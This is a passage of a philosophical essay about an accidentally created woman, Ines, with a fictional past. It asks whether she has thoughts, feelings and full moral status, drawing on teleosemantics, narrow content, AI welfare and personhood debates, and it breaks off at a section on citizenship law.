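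Many people cannot believe that Swampman has no thoughts. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports that in an informal survey of like-minded colleagues, Swampman was their main obstacle to accepting a function-based theory. Papineau answers that this reaction proves little. We recognise water by its look and taste, but chemists discovered that it is H2O, so a liquid that merely looked and tasted the same would be fake water. He thinks selection is likewise the hidden nature of representation, so Swampman only appears to have thoughts.

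Peter Schulte objected that being H2O explains how water behaves, whereas a brain state's history doesn't explain how it works now. Papineau replied that a hidden nature has to explain why certain features go together across many cases. For example, animals that represent the world can typically identify a thing from different angles and adjust their responses through experience. Such systems evolved many times, and similar selective pressures explain why they share these features.

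Papineau himself says this argument depends on Swampman being imaginary. If the world contained many swamp people, the things we call representers wouldn't all share a history of selection. So if Ines turned up, she would be weak evidence against the theory on which she has no thoughts, and ten thousand people like her would be strong evidence. It would be strange if her right not to be locked in a barn depended on how many others like her existed.

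Papineau may be right about which category is most useful to biologists without having shown that it matters morally. He concedes that selection may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. He also holds that nothing is a tiger unless it descends from the first tigers, so on his view a perfect copy of a tiger made by lightning in a swamp wouldn't be one. But it would be just as dangerous. Similarly, if Ines has only replica-desires, they still keep her awake at night and get her out of the barn when someone leaves the door open. Premise 1 is plausible if "desire" covers these states, but then premise 3 looks false. If "desire" means only states with the right ancestry, premise 1 needs a new defence.

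### Whether Ines can feel pain

If Fred Dretske's theory is right, a defender of Ines may not be able to argue that hitting her would surely hurt her even if she has no thoughts. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* quotes the theory's central thesis that all mental facts are facts about representation, and all facts about representation are facts about informational functions. An experience represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and Dretske took functions to come from history.

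In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske separates the vehicle of an experience, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The vehicle is in the head, but the content typically isn't, just as a newspaper report can be on your kitchen table while the earthquake it describes is in Peru. If what an experience is like depends on its content, two people with identical brains could have different experiences, and someone without the right history would have no experiences. On this view, Ines would shout and hop about when she stubbed her toe, but she would feel no pain.

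Suppose she then needs her appendix out. If Dretske is right, she would feel no pain without an anaesthetic, though she might have to be held still. But no sensible surgeon would leave it out, even one who found his theory quite persuasive, because the anaesthetic costs little and operating without it would be torture if the theory is wrong.

Other function-based theorists don't go as far as Dretske. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Papineau have argued that a being can be conscious without having any states that are really about anything. On this view, Ines would feel pain but have no thoughts. But experience and content seem to come together. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a state with content.

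Pain is easier to separate from content than the sight of something red. A man who has lost a leg may feel a cramp in the missing foot. If the cramp represents the foot at all, it misrepresents it, but it still hurts. This doesn't prove that pain could exist without any content, because a state that misrepresents something still has content. But the man wants the cramp to stop because of how it feels, not because of what it represents. If Ines's pain feels the same, she has the same reason to want it to stop, and other people have a reason not to cause it.

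This reply denies premise 1, because it implies that Ines has a claim against cruelty whether or not she has beliefs, desires or plans. The same reply is needed to explain why newborn babies have that claim, if they don't yet have desires in the full sense. But Ines might need more than a claim against cruelty. If she had only sensations, people would have a reason to keep her comfortable but no reason to ask what she wanted.

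### Narrow content

A philosopher can argue that Ines also has wants by appealing to narrow content, which exact internal duplicates share. If an ordinary woman, Clare, had the same brain as Ines, any narrow content in Clare's thoughts about her mother or her lunch would also be in Ines's thoughts.

It is less clear what narrow content is. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987 that it is a function, in the mathematical sense, from contexts to wide contents. You supply a context and the function gives you what the thought is about in that context. Let N be the narrow content that Oscar and Twin Oscar share when they think "water". Then:

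N(Earth) = H2O
N(Twin Earth) = XYZ

If each man looks at a glass and thinks "That glass contains water", the function gives these results:

| Where he learned the word | What he believes | If the glass holds H2O | If the glass holds XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | It contains H2O | True | False |
| Twin Earth | It contains XYZ | False | True |

The context has to include where a person acquired the concept, not just where he is now. If someone flew Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, his thoughts about water would still be about H2O when he woke up, and he would be wrong to think there was water in the tap.

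This is a problem for Ines because she didn't acquire the concept anywhere. She has the function N but no history to put into it. Fodor recognised that N alone doesn't make a thought true or false, so she would have something like half a thought. The obvious repair is to treat the place where she appeared as her context, since she has no earlier surroundings that could compete with it. But this goes beyond Fodor's definition, and it gives her thoughts about water only by relying on her present surroundings.

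David Chalmers's version suits her better. He starts from *scenarios*, which are complete hypotheses about how the world might be, including who and where the thinker is. A hypothesis counts as a scenario if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. The narrow content of a thought is how it divides scenarios into those that fit it and those that don't. To sort a scenario, we suppose that it is actual and ask whether the thought would then be true.

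The thought that the lakes contain water is true if the lakes around us turn out to be full of H2O. It is also true if they turn out to have been full of XYZ all along, because we should then say that water is XYZ. The thought that water is H2O is true in the first scenario and false in the second. Oscar and Twin Oscar divide up the scenarios in the same way, and so does Ines, although she has never seen a lake.

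On this account she can be right or wrong from the start. When the farmer hands her a glass of clear liquid and she thinks it is water, she is right if it is the same stuff as in the nearby lakes and wrong if it is gin. Her belief that she grew up by a harbour is false, because it excludes the scenario she is actually in, but she has to be able to think to be mistaken about her childhood.

A third group of philosophers, including Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, think that experience itself determines some content. They argue that some content depends only on what experience is like, and that what experience is like depends only on what is inside a person. They imagine aliens who build an exact copy of your brain and keep it matching yours by feeding it signals from a computer. Plausibly, the copy would have experiences like yours, and it would seem to the copy, as it does to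 you, that a page was in front of it.

If this argument works for the brain, it also works for Ines, who has a whole body and a real field to look at. But a follower of Dretske won't accept it, because they reject the second premise. The argument may also prove too little, because if only perception gets its content from experience, Ines can see the farmer but may not be able to plan an escape from him. Some defenders claim that believing and wanting also have their own distinctive feel, which gives them content too, but this is much more controversial than the claim about perception.

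### Attacks on narrow content

All these accounts have well-known problems. On Fodor's, nobody can say what the narrow content of a thought is, because every English word we could state it in already has wide content. Ned Block defended a different account, on which a state's narrow content comes from its role in reasoning, but even he wondered whether this was really content. Chalmers has to describe his scenarios without words like "water" whose reference could differ on some twin planet, and critics doubt that enough words would be left.

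In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made the most sustained attack on narrow content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that narrow contents wouldn't be useful, not that no one could assign them to thoughts. To be useful, they hold, a thought's content should at least determine whether the thought is true in the circumstances in which it occurs.

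Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, one in room 250 and the other in room 251, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Their thoughts have the same narrow content, but only one is true. Most defenders of narrow content can explain this by saying that a content is true or false relative to a world, a person and a time. So Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. He thinks "Kit is human" twice at the same moment, once in each half of his brain. The name refers to a person on his left in one thought and to a wax figure on his right in the other. The two thoughts share a world, a person, a time and a narrow content, yet one is true and the other false.

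Defenders could add another item to the list, such as a place, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne produce new counterexamples. They conclude that the only additions that would work, such as making truth relative to each individual thought, lead to extreme relativism. Anandi Hattiangadi replies that the two halves of Mirror Man's brain are in effect two thinkers. That may be right, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that don't involve a divided brain. Other critics suggest assigning content to a person's whole state of mind rather than to single thoughts, which would avoid the Mirror Man problem, though it would give less detail.

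Chalmers's reply is the most useful one for Ines. He suggests that content could depend on which thinker and which thought is involved, as long as everything it depends on is internal. Exact duplicates might then differ in content, so we could no longer argue that Ines has whatever content Clare would have had. But this account doesn't require Ines to have had a past, so she could still have content of her own.

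Even if Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne were entirely right, premise 3 wouldn't follow. We would be left with wide content, which can depend on a person's present surroundings as well as on their history.

### Acquiring thoughts quickly

Fodor later stopped relying on narrow content to explain how Swampman has thoughts. In a passage that Jackman quotes, he argues that what a person's thoughts mean depends on what *would* cause them, not on what has caused them. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would in the situations most like his own, so he means water by the word. The same reasoning applies to Ines. The drawback, according to Jackman, is that this account gives Oscar and Twin Oscar the same meaning if they suddenly change places, which conflicts with Putnam's verdict.

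Jackman tries to keep both verdicts. When we interpret people, we consider both how they have used a word and how they are disposed to use it, and past use usually counts for more. Twin Oscar's past use ties his word to XYZ. Swampman has no past use to outweigh his dispositions, so his word means water straight away. Jackman also thinks that what Swampman goes on to say about water helps settle what he means now. This part is less convincing than the appeal to dispositions, because it would allow somebody who shot Ines in her first minute to deny that she had ever meant anything.

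Lalor accepts that mental content needs a history but thinks a very short one can be enough. He imagines a Swampman who forms with his hand already moving to shoo away a fly. At first, the Swampman's states aren't about a fly. He soon stops waving if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and swats at it. By then, Lalor argues, the states that control his hand are about the fly. If someone kept moving a Swampman from planet to planet before he could finish looking at anything, Lalor thinks he would have no thoughts, because nothing would tie him to any one place.

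If Lalor is right, premise 3 is true but barely affects Ines. She has no thoughts at exactly nine o'clock, but a few seconds later she is thinking about the wet grass. That gap is too short for anyone to reach her and lock her up before she has rights. Strict followers of Millikan and Neander would still object that she is only replica-swatting and replica-thinking, but that objection has the earlier problem of the woman of ninety who has never had a thought.

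### Wanting to see her mother

These replies make it reasonable to treat Ines as someone with thoughts and interests, but they don't make her memories true. On her first evening she asks a nurse to telephone her mother, giving a name and describing a woman with grey hair and a bad hip. She feels the wish to reach her mother. It makes her cry, and it would send her to the railway station if she knew which train to take. But the wish isn't about anyone, because no such woman ever lived.

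Papineau admits that even people who credit Swampman with thoughts may doubt that he can think about particular people, such as Papineau's wife Rose, whom Swampman has never met. But if Swampman goes home and has dinner with Rose, he will be thinking about her by the end of the meal. Ines can't do the same, because she can't meet a woman who doesn't exist. Jackman compares such cases to ancient talk of Dionysus. People who prayed to him had thoughts, though there was nobody for the thoughts to be about.

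A wish for something that doesn't exist can still explain what someone does. Gabriel Segal made this point about concepts such as witch and phlogiston, which refer to nothing. People who believed in witches reasoned about them, feared them and acted on that fear, just as they would have if witches were real. In the same way, Ines really does want something, even though nobody can give it to her, and the nurse would be wrong to conclude otherwise.

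If a hired actress with grey hair and a limp came to the ward and played the mother well, Ines might stop crying, but she wouldn't have what she wanted. Clare, who would have had the same wish in the same words, could have fulfilled it by catching a train. The two wishes would have their narrow content in common, but that wouldn't give Ines a mother.

Later contact with the world can't give a being without a history a home or a country. Suppose she seems to remember growing up in Cork. When she first comes into existence, it may be unclear whether her word "Ireland" refers to Ireland, since she has had no contact with the place. A few days later she has looked at a map and talked to an Irish doctor, so she can certainly think about Ireland. This doesn't make her Irish, but it does make it clearer that her belief about where she was born is false.

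Some of Ines's wishes don't depend on the past in this way. She wants to be warm, to know what has happened to her and not to be alone, and other people can help with all of these. They can also meet part of the need behind her wish for her mother. If an older woman in the village grows fond of her, Ines may get the care she misses, even though the wish itself will never come true.

### Interests individuated by content

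Computer programs that keep memories and pursue goals raise a similar question, since someone can start one with memories of things it never did. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) define a self by four things: treating certain states as one's own, remembering a past, having a picture of oneself, and having goals. Each counts only if it guides what the system does. Whether two systems have the same self depends on how similar these contents and their effects are now, not on how they arose. A system that starts with memories of a fictional past still holds them as its own.

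Ines clearly has a functional self. Her memories of the harbour town belong to it, even though the events never happened. If Clare had existed, the two women would have had the same functional self when their brains matched. But this wouldn't entitle Ines to Clare's house, because Yoshizawa and Kanai don't claim that having the same functional self makes two beings numerically identical.

They propose an experiment that resembles Ines's case. One AI agent would acquire memories through its own dealings, and another would receive the same memories, in different words, from a third party. They predict that the two agents would behave alike in matters that concern themselves. The experiment would be a good test of whether their four components explain behaviour, but it couldn't refute premise 3, because defenders of that premise already expect Swampman to behave exactly like Davidson.

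Yoshizawa and Kanai argue that such a system may have interests even if nobody knows whether it is conscious, because some theories base welfare on desires or projects rather than feelings. They distinguish interests by content, so two copies with the same goals are separate bearers of the same interests. Deleting one copy need not frustrate any interest if the other continues the same projects, and a thousand matching copies don't have a thousand times as much at stake. Once the copies have different experiences, each acquires goals and memories that the others lack, so deleting one could do more harm.

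This works well for some goals. If Nadia was writing a history of lighthouses when the machine copied her, and either woman finishes it, the history exists. It works badly for what each woman wants for herself. Both wake up thinking "I want to live in my house with Tom", and if the original gets the house and Tom, the copy gets nothing. The same thought expresses a different wish in each woman, just as "I am in room 250" can be true in one office and false in the next. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow for an agent that cares about its own continuation, and they accept that copies may count separately if welfare depends on experience. But most people want to go on living and avoid pain themselves, so for human copies these exceptions would cover most of what matters.

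The two women therefore have separate interests from the moment they wake, before anything different has happened to them. They gain more as their lives diverge. After a year, the copy may have moved to Norway, learned to sail and promised to teach a neighbour's son. If she then drowned, her plans would be lost even if the original were safe at home with Tom, because the original never had them.

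## Moral status that does not depend on origin

Ines could have thoughts, feelings and interests and still lack moral status, if status also requires something else, such as human parents or a community that accepts her. Her defenders therefore want a non-contingent account of status. But people who call human dignity non-contingent can mean several things by it:

- *Independence of history*: beings that are alike now have the same status, however they came to exist.
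- *Independence of recognition*: a being has its status whether or not anyone acknowledges it.
- *Permanence*: a being can't lose its status as long as it exists.

At nine o'clock Ines has no history and nobody has noticed her, so she needs a moral status that depends on neither history nor recognition. That status does not need to be permanent, at least until she is old or ill.

### What status might rest on

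Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer think a being needs it to have any interests, and so to have any moral status. Whether Ines can suffer doesn't depend on what anyone believes about her, and it depends on her past only if Dretske was right that experience needs a history. But she could lose sentience if an injury left her irreversibly unconscious.

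Other philosophers reserve full moral status for beings with more sophisticated capacities, such as self-awareness or long-term planning. Ines has these on her first morning, though she could lose them to dementia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard objection is that such accounts leave out babies.

Kant based dignity on autonomy, the capacity to set goals by reasoning about what to do. Christine Korsgaard defends this with an argument that applies to the farmer. He thinks his hay is worth cutting because he has chosen to keep cattle. By relying on that choice, he treats his own capacity to choose as valuable, and so, she argues, he must value the same capacity in everyone. The last step is open to doubt, since he might value his own capacity the way he values his own children, without thinking that everyone's capacity matters equally. If the argument works,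 though, it covers Ines, because it does not depend on birth.

In John Rawls's political version, citizens count as free and equal because they have two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. But they think the powers require persistence, and they are unsure whether "momentary personhood" is coherent.

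The requirement that a person persist over time doesn't count against Ines when she is a minute old. Those who require persistence do so because a person needs memory, stable dispositions and continuing commitments. Ines has a working memory and a settled character from the start, and she will probably live for decades. A man who shot her when she was a minute old couldn't plead that she was too short-lived to be a person, since he would have cut her life short himself.

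In *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, Register (2023) bases the status of persons on self-concern, a pattern of attitudes in which someone cares about herself in the first person. When Ines stubs her toe, it hurts, she takes the toe to be part of her, and she wants to protect it. She has these attitudes within seconds of her first stumble, and nobody else has to approve of them.

### Why species membership may fail Ines

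Being human looks like a more secure basis for status than any of these, because nobody stops being human by falling ill. It would also cover babies and Carla, but it might not cover Ines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that species membership may depend on whom one can mate with, on having the right DNA or on whom one is born of. Ines could have children with an ordinary man, and her DNA is like anyone else's, but she wasn't born of anybody. Biologists often treat a species as a lineage, to which an animal belongs only if it descends from earlier members. By that standard, which Papineau applied to tigers, Ines wouldn't be human.

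People who base moral status on species membership usually also grant full status to beings with sophisticated capacities, which would include Ines. But suppose the accident had produced a newborn instead, and a nurse laid it beside a baby with a mother. If species are lineages, the baby with a mother has full status, while the other may have no more status than a kitten with similar abilities. The nurse could not find any difference between the babies by examining them, so it is hard to believe that she may treat them so differently.

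Jeff McMahan raises a similar problem with chimpanzees. Suppose scientists create cognitively enhanced Superchimps, which come to outnumber the ordinary ones. The species norm would then be much higher, and the ordinary chimps would gain moral status without having changed at all.

According to *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, we normally identify a creature as a person by seeing that it is a human animal, before we look for self-consciousness or emotion in it. In practice, people don't check its ancestry. The farmer identifies Ines this way when he sees her across the field. This explains why he will treat her as a person, but he could still be wrong to.

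| Basis of status | Independent of history? | Independent of recognition? | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes, unless feeling needs a history | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated capacities | Yes, unless thought needs a history | Yes | No |
| Membership of a rational kind | Only if the kind doesn't require descent | Yes | Yes |
| Self-concern | Yes, unless caring needs a history | Yes | No |
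| Species membership | No, if a species is a lineage | Yes | Yes |

A moral status that can never be lost tends to depend on a being's history. If a woman keeps her status after losing all her capacities, it must rest on something other than what she is like now. That is usually her species, her parents or what she used to be able to do, all of which depend on her past. Korsgaard counts infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as rational agents, presumably because they belong to a rational kind, but this requires an explanation of what makes a being a member of that kind. Ines is therefore better off with a status that rests on what she is like now, even though she could one day lose it.

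### The duplication argument

The two babies suggest a general argument. Clare, the woman who might have had an ordinary upbringing and ended up with the same brain as Ines, could have had the same body as well. The argument is then:

1. Exact internal duplicates have the same moral status.
2. Ines is an exact internal duplicate of a possible woman, Clare, who was born in the usual way.
3. Clare would have full moral status.

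So Ines has full moral status.

Hardly anyone would deny premise 3. Premise 2 requires only that an ordinary life could have led to a body and brain like Ines's, not that Clare exists. If Ines has a scar on her knee, we can suppose that Clare got the same scar by falling off a bicycle. An accident might arrange a few atoms in a way that no upbringing could, but such a small difference couldn't affect anybody's status, so a near duplicate is enough. Clare only illustrates what status a woman like Ines would have, so it doesn't matter here that a merely possible woman couldn't entitle Ines to a house.

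Premise 1 resembles the principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that in vitro fertilisation doesn't affect a child's status, and that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. They compare the opposite view to the old belief that a person's status depends on bloodline or caste.

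The examples of clones and IVF babies support the principle less strongly for Ines, because they have ancestors and she does not. Still, it would be odd to hold that an unusual origin makes no difference but having no parents does. The natural reason for accepting the clone is that she is a baby like any other, and we can see that without looking up her family tree.

The principle allows origins to matter indirectly. If something goes wrong before birth and a baby develops without a higher brain, its status may differ from that of other babies, but only because the baby itself is different. The principle is also compatible with parents and makers having special duties.

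The principle is weaker than premise 1 in one way, because it applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. A follower of Dretske could accept it and say that it doesn't apply to Ines because she has no experiences. To accept premise 1 as well, he would have to either give Ines full status even though he thinks she feels nothing, or deny full status to Clare.

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* includes a shorter version of the principle, along with the claim that people can have duties to someone who doesn't exist yet. If a man hides a trap in the field on Sunday, and Ines forms next to it on Monday and steps in it, he has wronged her, although she had no status when he set it.

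Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument relies on a weaker assumption, that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Schwitzgebel (2023) restates the argument in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*. Someone could accept the assumption and still think that history is relevant, but would then have to explain how. Having no parents would easily explain why Ines couldn't inherit anything, but it is much harder to see how it could justify locking her in a barn.

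### Testing the first premise

A being with moral status matters for its own sake. Breaking Ines's arm is bad because of what it does to her, and breaking Clare's arm would do the same to Clare. Many objects differ in value from their exact duplicates, but they are valuable for other reasons. A ten-pound note is valuable because other people will accept it, and a perfect forgery is worth nothing. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is worth far less than the original, which is valuable partly because of what Vermeer achieved.

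Being unique may also matter. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that destroying something both as complex as a human being and unique could be an especially terrible crime, and that minds with backup copies might have a different moral status. If so, premise 1 is false, because a woman can acquire a copy without changing inside. This view wouldn't harm Ines, who has no copies. But Schwitzgebel thinks that people who argue this way overrate the value of being impossible to duplicate. He seems right, because a man who pushes Nadia off a cliff has murdered her even if her copy is alive and well in Norway.

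Dementia is a harder test. Suppose a retired teacher can no longer recognise anyone or follow a sentence, and an accident produces an exact duplicate of her. Some people would say the teacher keeps full moral status because she once had sophisticated capacities, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear how to defend this. Her duplicate never had those capacities, so on this view the two may differ in status.

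Some of the difference we feel between the teacher and the duplicate comes from special reasons people have to look after the teacher, which have nothing to do with status. She may have left instructions about her care, and her daughter may visit every Sunday. It still seems wrong to use the duplicate for painful experiments that nobody would perform on the teacher. Anyone who disagrees can limit premise 1 to beings that have sophisticated capacities now, and the limited version is enough for Ines.

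### Status through other people

Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think status can come from relationships. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. Her view would include people with cognitive disabilities so severe that accounts based on capacities exclude them. It also fits the way many parents think, since they don't usually defend a disabled child's status by listing the child's abilities.

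Kittay treats being a mother's child as a sufficient condition for moral status, not a necessary one. Ines is nobody's child, but she can still qualify through her capacities. The view fails a being who forms by accident with a disability like Carla's, because that being has neither the capacities nor a mother. Babies born in the usual way can raise a similar problem. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (Häyry, 2016) argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's, which relies on psychological capacities, is enough by itself to support what the two philosophers want to say about infants with severe cognitive disabilities or without family support.

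McMahan objects that a relationship gives reasons only to the people in it, whereas moral status must give reasons to everyone, even a visiting Martian. Kittay could answer that everyone has a reason to respect a girl because she is somebody's daughter. But a stranger who respects the girl only for her mother's sake is not respecting her for her own sake.

Ines's claim to rights is in doubt only on views that make some relation to other people *necessary* for having them. Margaret Gilbert argues that if having rights involves the authority to demand that others respect them, then rights must come from an actual joint commitment. On this view, Ines would have no such authority at nine o'clock, though she might acquire some as soon as she and the farmer agreed on anything. Darby (2009), in *Rights, Race, and Recognition*, goes further, arguing that all rights are products of social recognition.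 He rejects the usual view that enslaved people in antebellum America had natural rights that their society failed to recognise.

This view has some merit. People invoke rights to change what others do, and an enslaved woman who told a trader about her natural right to freedom would not have deterred him. The view also does not require anyone to approve of slavery, since an act can be cruel and wrong without violating a right.

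However, it is unclear whose recognition counts. Lyons (2013), in *The Social Dimension of Rights*, raises the problem that each of us typically belongs to several social groups. Enslaved people recognised claims among themselves that slaveholders denied, so an enslaved woman might have had a right in one group but not in the other. If recognition by any group is enough, two friends could give each other rights against everyone else. But if only the most powerful group's recognition counts, the people who most need rights will be the least likely to have them.

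Isolated people make the difficulty clearer. Suppose a woman lives alone on an uncharted island, and the crew of a passing ship shoot at her for sport. They wrong her, and it would be strange if they could defend themselves by saying that nobody had heard of her. Darby's supporters can reply that recognition may be general. If the sailors' own society forbids shooting anyone, the rule covers her before anybody knows she exists.

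This reply helps Ines too. If she appears in a country where law and public opinion forbid assaulting anyone, she may have a right against assault from the first moment, even on Darby's view. But if she had appeared in Charleston in 1850 with dark skin, a trader might have seized and sold her, and on Darby's view he would not have violated any right of hers. She would have been just as frightened there as in the field, and had just as much to lose. If she has the right in the field because of what she is like, she would have had it in Charleston too.

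### Personites

If status depends only on what is inside a being, far more beings may have it than people assume. The philosopher Mark Johnston raised this problem in two papers, from 2016 and 2017. On many views of how things persist, a life is spread out in time much as a road is spread out in space, and any stretch of that life is also an object. Johnston calls the person-like stretches *personites*. One of Clare's personites might last from when she wakes up on Monday until Friday night. During that time it has her body and, it seems, her thoughts and feelings.

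In *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, Dorr and Hawthorne (2024) reconstruct his argument in three premises. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself.

1. Necessarily, every person has moral status.
2. If something lacks moral status, its intrinsic properties guarantee that it does.
3. Many personites have only intrinsic properties that a person could have.

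So many personites have moral status.

Ines's case makes premise 3 tempting. If Clare had lived an ordinary life, the part of it that began at nine o'clock on Monday could have felt the same as Ines's whole life. Ines is a person, so a person could have been just like that part of Clare. So anyone who uses the duplication argument to defend Ines seems to have to give moral status to that part of Clare too.

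This would make ordinary life almost impossible. If Clare spends a miserable year studying for a better job, the personites that end in December get the misery and never see the job. If she goes to prison for a theft, the prison also holds innumerable personites that began after the theft and never stole anything. Longer lives would count for far too much, too. A life of *n* days contains

n(n + 1)/2

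unbroken stretches of whole days, counting the life itself. This comes to about 107 million for someone who lives to forty and 427 million for someone who lives to eighty, so living twice as long would give a person roughly four times as many claimants.

Johnston thinks these results are absurd and blames the views of reality that imply personites exist. But there are reasons to believe in them. In a series of possible brain operations, each slightly more drastic than the last, the patient would plainly survive the mildest and plainly be replaced by someone else in the most drastic. There is no sharp physical break anywhere in the series. Dorr and Hawthorne argue that there must then be many overlapping objects, only one of which is the patient, that cease to exist at different points in the series.

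They reject premise 3 instead. They argue that a thing's intrinsic properties include being that very thing, and that some personites couldn't have been people under any circumstances. They also see no good reason to think that more than one conscious being is sitting in Clare's chair. This answer creates a problem for the duplication argument, because only Ines has the property of being Ines, so in their sense she and Clare aren't intrinsic duplicates either. A defender of Ines can reply that duplicates need to match only in their *qualities*, which don't include being one particular thing rather than another. The defender can also limit the premise about duplicates to conscious beings, so that it doesn't apply to stretches of Clare's life.

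Theodore Sider gives a simpler answer, that a thing is conscious only if it isn't part of a larger conscious thing. Many ordinary words work like this. All of a house except its back door would be a house if it stood alone, but someone who owns one house doesn't own dozens. On this view, Clare's Monday to Friday isn't a second person, because it is part of her longer life. Ines's life isn't part of a longer one, so here her lack of a past counts in her favour. Register notes that this answer makes consciousness depend on what lies outside a being, which is contentious. It does seem odd for a being's ability to feel a toothache on Wednesday to depend on what happened the week before.

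Register thinks mental capacities alone can't explain why people matter and personites don't, since a personite seems to share the capacities of the person it belongs to. He proposes that a person is the *object* of a pattern of self-concern. For example, if Clare regrets a quarrel from last year and dreads an operation next spring, her attitudes concern someone who was there for the quarrel and will be there for the operation, and no five-day personite fits that description. Register also mentions Alex Kaiserman's proposal that persons are momentary stages, but thinks it must be supplemented with the idea of self-concern.

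Ines complicates Register's answer, because some of her concern is for a woman who grew up by a harbour, and no such woman exists. But she also worries about where she will sleep tonight, and that concern is for herself. Register doesn't require people to be able to predict their own states of mind accurately, so a mistaken view of the past probably doesn't disqualify her either. We don't need to choose among these answers to defend Ines, because each of them can exclude mere parts of lives without excluding a whole life that starts late.

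### What full status gives Ines

If Ines has full moral status, the strong presumption against killing or mistreating her has held since nine o'clock. It can be outweighed. If she carried a deadly infection, doctors might have to isolate her, but they would still have reason to regret it. Some philosophers think we also have a strong reason to help beings with full status and to treat them fairly. For example, if a flood forced the village into a school hall, she should get the same share of the blankets as anyone else.

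McMahan's account of equal status implies that killing Ines would be as wrong as killing anyone else with the same status, whatever her age, intelligence or social circumstances. A murderer who chose her because nobody would miss her would cause less grief than if he killed a woman with a family, but he would wrong her just as badly.

These are all general rights, which Ines holds against everyone. Her moral status can't give her special rights, because it doesn't connect her to any particular person. Nor can it make her a citizen of a particular country. If she appears in a field in Kent, her moral status gives the British government the same reasons as it gives the government of Peru, so it can't explain why Britain in particular should issue her a passport. Rawls's moral powers qualify someone to be an equal member of a society, but they don't settle which society, since Ines would have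 the same powers wherever she had appeared.

### When status is in doubt

Someone who thinks a mind needs a history may be unsure whether Ines has any moral status. Schwitzgebel discusses a similar uncertainty about future AI systems. He says a being has *debatable personhood* if it is reasonable to think it may be a person and also reasonable to think it may fall far short. Whether a being's personhood is debatable depends on other people's evidence, so Ines may know that her toe hurts while a philosopher wonders whether she feels anything.

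Beings whose personhood is debatable create what Eric Schwitzgebel calls the full rights dilemma. If we refuse them full rights, we may enslave or kill people, but if we grant them full rights and they aren't persons, we may sacrifice real people for things with no interests worth the sacrifice. He imagines a fire with six robots in one room and five human beings in another, and time to empty only one room. If the robots have equal rights, the rescuers should save them and let the five people die.

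A possible compromise is to weight a being's rights by the probability that it is a person. Suppose that probability is 15% for each robot, and rescuers must choose between saving five people from a fire and saving the robots in another room. Six robots count as 0.9 of a person, so the rescuers should save the people. Thirty-four robots count as 5.1, so with that many or more, the rescuers should save the robots. Schwitzgebel finds this compromise unsatisfactory because, if the robots are persons, it makes them second-class citizens.

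The compromise would be unfair to Ines even if people were almost sure that she is a person. Suppose a doctor is 95% confident that she is, and has one ventilator for Ines and a woman with a birth certificate who needs it equally. The compromise counts Ines for slightly less, so the other woman gets it. Tossing a coin would be fairer, because if a hundred people like Ines were each in this position, the compromise would make all hundred lose, although the doctor thinks that about ninety-five of them have as strong a claim as their rivals.

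Schwitzgebel and Garza would prefer to avoid the dilemma by not making beings of doubtful status. This is sensible advice for companies, but nobody decided to make Ines. Her case is also less evenly balanced than the robots', because she has a living human brain and the main reasons for doubting that she has a mind come from theories that require a history. In most situations, treating her as a person requires little more than a bed, some food and a doctor's time. Looking after ten thousand people like her would be expensive, as it would be for ten thousand refugees.

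In *Shifting the Moral Burden* (2021), L. Syd M Johnson recalls that until a few decades ago doctors presumed that premature babies couldn't feel pain, and didn't count their reactions to surgery as evidence. It took later experiments to show that the babies felt pain and that untreated surgical pain did them lasting harm. Johnson concludes that we should stop making vulnerable beings pass a test and should look instead at what moral agents are responsible for. This can't remove every doubt about whom those responsibilities cover, but it suggests that when a being appears to be in pain, the burden of proof lies with the person who may be causing it.

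Governments have a further reason not to hold Ines's origin against her. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain, Rawls wanted a political idea of the person that doesn't rely on disputed doctrines about the mind or the soul, because citizens who reasonably disagree about them still have to live under the same laws. A judge may privately believe that no brain can think without the right evolutionary history. But if he denied Ines protection from assault on that ground, he would be imposing a contested philosophical theory on her, much as if he had asked her to prove she had a soul.

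## How the law treats people whose origin is unknown

If Ines applies for a country's passport, an official will need a rule that makes her a citizen of that country. Most countries rely on three such rules. Under *jus soli* (right of the soil), people are citizens because they were born in the country. Under *jus sanguinis* (right of blood), they are citizens because a parent was one. *Naturalisation* lets a foreigner become a citizen by applying, usually after several years of lawful residence.

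Countries combine these rules differently. A baby born to two tourists in Ohio is an American citizen, but one born to two tourists in Kent isn't British, because since 1983 Britain has generally required a parent who is a citizen or is settled there.

### Descent and naturalisation

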